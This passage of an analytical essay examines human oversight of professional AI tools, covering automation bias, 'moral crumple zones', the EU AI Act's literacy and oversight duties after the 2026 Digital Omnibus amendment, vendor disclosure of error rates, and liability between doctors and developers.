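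Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrode risk scores, they frequently did so to detain people whom the software had recommended releasing. Explanations of the software's reasoning sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Green also sees a contradiction in agencies buying software because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to catch its mistakes.

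Green's other objection is that a human reviewer makes a bad tool look acceptable. After Detroit police arrested a Black man on a false facial match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the companies behind the system also blamed its operators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and what evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would then have to approve.

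Green's doubts count least against rules for citations, because a lawyer can look up whether a case exists. They count most against rules for diagnoses and valuations, where professionals can't look up the answer, as a judge can't when predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The proposal would also suit hospitals, which could be required to show that their doctors catch a tool's errors before buying it for all of them.

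Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose spreading oversight over several people with different information. A radiologist corrects the report on one patient, a developer watches for falling accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining. This arrangement gives the search for rare failures to people who see enough cases to find them. However, the paper presents a framework, not a trial, so it can't show that the arrangement catches more errors.

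### Blame without control

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of how much was left, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Plant managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe behind the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Newspapers still blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts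 that the operators made mistakes, but they were working from the wrong information.

Whether a professional is in the same position depends on whether she had the information, time and authority to catch the error. The Delaware lawyer had all three because opposing counsel had told him where his brief was wrong and he could read the decisions. A doctor is much closer to Elish's operators if her hospital chose the scribe, keeps no transcript and books her patients back to back.

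The evidence that blaming users keeps them alert is poor, because pilots in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues did no better when researchers made them more accountable. A regulator could instead punish users' ignorance of a failure only if the vendor or employer had disclosed it to them or their profession had widely reported it. Users would still have to check their work, but they would not have to discover the tool's weaknesses alone.

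### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has tried giving employers a general duty to educate their staff about AI. Under its AI Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation or person that uses one at work. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act (2026), shows that these rules can apply to firms outside the EU. They cover a London surveying firm, for instance, if a client in Dublin uses the output of its AI system.

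Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them. They had to consider what these people already knew, where they would use the system and whom it would affect. So a clinic could not assume that a general video about chatbots would prepare doctors to use an AI scribe. But the article set no syllabus or test, and it did not define "sufficient".

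On 19 November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed taking this duty off organisations and having the Commission and the member states encourage them to educate their staff instead. The EU's data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion in January 2026 that a duty on governments should complement the organisations' own duty, not replace it. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments to the proposal in March. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force* (2026), and the law took effect on 27 July.

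The final text, published in the Official Journal (European Union, 2026), keeps the duty on organisations but weakens it. Providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

| Version of Article 4 | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from February 2025 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as far as they can |
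| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | The Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to take such measures |
| Amended, from July 2026 | Providers and deployers, with public support | Take measures to support literacy, with no guaranteed level for anyone |

The lawmakers gave their reasons for the change in the introduction to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). Organisations had reported that a strict duty did not suit all of them, and it burdened small firms in particular. The original words "to their best extent" already made this a duty of effort, and the change removed the level that the effort was supposed to reach. An independent guide to the Act, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, therefore overstates the change when it describes it as one from a duty of result to a duty of effort.

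The disclaimer is reasonable, given how little anyone knows about which courses work. A firm could hardly guarantee a level of understanding that researchers have trouble measuring. But the old wording at least let an investigator ask whether staff knew enough, whereas a firm can now point to its course and has less reason to find out whether the course changed anything. The Act's list of fines also doesn't mention Article 4, so penalties depend on national law.

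The article covers only the AI literacy of "staff" and others acting on a deployer's behalf, so a sole practitioner with no employees may have nobody to educate. Her professional body's rules would then have to cover her own literacy.

The amendment could improve on the original because it requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, to recommend common objectives. If one of those objectives were for staff to accept fewer wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones, employers could measure more than training attendance.

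### Overseers of high-risk systems

The Act is stricter about systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, interpret and override their output, stop them, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

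These duties were due to apply from August 2026. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive fields, such as education and the courts, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, such as many medical devices. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for such products if other laws give equal protection, but it can't use that power to limit a hospital's duties under Article 26.

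Many tools that professionals use will never come under these articles. Software that helps a judge research the law is high-risk, but a law firm's research tool generally isn't, and neither is an AI scribe that only drafts notes. For tools that aren't high-risk, Article 4 imposes the main EU duty to teach users.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias, but they doubt that naming automation bias in the AI Act will achieve much. The Act expressly makes the provider responsible for awareness of the bias, but the deployer controls several of its causes, including workload and training. They think Article 26 can plausibly cover these causes, though it doesn't mention the bias. They also fear that providers will simply add a notice to the instructions, which they think should not be enough because Article 14 requires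 oversight to be effective.

Proving a breach would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong decision rarely shows why somebody made it. Researchers can compare the same people's decisions with and without AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a trial that did this with 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. A court usually has only the decision in front of it, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect it to rely on experts, who might examine the working conditions or how quickly the overseer approved each output.

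Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act names only one bias, so a provider worried about Article 14 might design a product that encourages under-reliance. They want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research, so that providers have to keep up with it.

Proof is easier if a regulator looks at many decisions instead of one. Suppose a tool is wrong on about 5% of scans, and a radiologist has overridden it on two of 600. About 30 of its readings were probably wrong, so she must have accepted around 28 of them. That shows the oversight isn't working, though it doesn't prove automation bias, since she may have been exhausted or short of time. A regulator could act on that without knowing her state of mind, provided somebody has measured the tool's error rate.

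### Employers in the professions

Professional rules already give employers part of the duty. Under the ABA's Model Rule 5.1, managing lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's lawyers follow the conduct rules. Rule 5.3 extends this to paralegals and outside services. Formal Opinion 512 applies both rules to generative AI. Managers must set clear policies on its use, and supervisors must ensure that staff are trained in the tools relevant to their work and in the risks.

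A firm can make reasonable efforts and still file invented law. In the Alabama case, the judge released the firm, Butler Snow, from discipline because it had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct. That seems fair, as the partner had ignored a policy he knew about. But writing a policy takes little effort, and regulators should ask what the firm did to check whether anyone followed it. The Model Rules apply to individual lawyers, so in most states the bar can discipline a manager but not the firm itself.

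Giving doctors time to check an AI scribe's notes is more useful than giving them another course. Checking 30 notes a day at two minutes each takes an hour. A hospital that uses the time saved by the scribe to book four more 15-minute appointments takes that hour away. A rule could require hospitals to schedule time for checking, and an inspector could easily verify this from the appointment book.

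International standards make audit firms responsible for the technology their auditors use. Firms that test a tool before releasing it should also test how many of its errors their auditors catch.

A sole practitioner is both user and employer, so dividing the duty between those roles doesn't help her. She can't test every update or make a large vendor answer her questions. Her professional body could test tools for its members. If a bar association tested the five most popular research tools each quarter, thousands of small practices could use the results.

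### What vendors should disclose

Users can learn a tool's failure rate only if someone publishes it. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, a provider's instructions for a high-risk system must state its accuracy and any known circumstances that may affect it. That duty takes effect on the same postponed dates as Article 14 and doesn't cover most AI scribes and legal research tools.

Under the 2026 amendment, if one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about the system's "known limitations and failure modes". The provider owes this information to the other manufacturer, not to the doctor or lawyer who will use the product. The provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

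For other tools, buyers have to ask the vendor, as RICS requires surveying firms to do. The answers are often too vague to use. The table compares unhelpful answers about a hypothetical AI scribe with answers a clinic could act on.

| Subject | Unhelpful answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Notes may be incomplete | Version 4 left out the allergy in 12 of 400 consultations where the patient mentioned one |
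| Pattern | Results vary with use | In nine of the 12, the patient described a reaction without using the word "allergic" |
| Method | We test thoroughly | In October 2026, two outside doctors compared each note with the recording |
| Limits | Unsuitable for some settings | We have not tested consultations with an interpreter |
| Updates | We improve the product continuously | We replaced the model on 1 December and have not yet repeated the allergy test |

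A doctor who reads the useful answers knows that she should ask about reactions and record them herself, and that the advice may be out of date. The vendor should always give the number of consultations. Twelve omissions in 400 consultations suggest a true rate between about 1.6% and 5.2%, while no omissions in 20 would rule out only rates above about 14%.

An omission rate reveals almost nothing about how the software works, so vendors would have a weak case for withholding it as a trade secret. They could more reasonably object that a vendor that published its rate would lose customers to one that did not. That is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory and to have every vendor use the same test. Independent markers would also be necessary, because a vendor that chose its own consultations could choose easy ones.

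A vendor's sales claims should also count in dividing the duty. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on the provider's promotional material, so a vendor that advertises a system as suitable for a task would find it hard to exclude that task in the small print.

### Liability between doctor and developer

A vendor's disclosures can also affect who pays when something goes wrong. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that no successor is planned. But the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software and includes duties to disclose evidence. Under the directive, courts can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively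 difficult.

Suppose cancer-detection software fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist misses it too. The patient could sue the hospital or the radiologist for negligence, and the developer for a defective product. Under the directive, the radiologist's mistake would not reduce what the developer owes the patient, although the developer might recover some of the money from the hospital. The directive covers injuries but not purely financial losses, so a client who loses money because of an AI error in a tax return would normally have to claim against the accountant. The accountant's contract with the vendor may leave the accountant bearing most of the loss.

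In the United States, makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices can generally satisfy their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. If courts treat diagnostic software the same way, developers will have an incentive to warn doctors about everything. Either a vague or a specific warning might shift the blame to the radiologist, but a specific one would be more useful to her. If she were warned that the software misses one in five tumours in dense breast tissue, she would know which scans to read again, whereas a notice to "review all output carefully" might not help her find the tumour.
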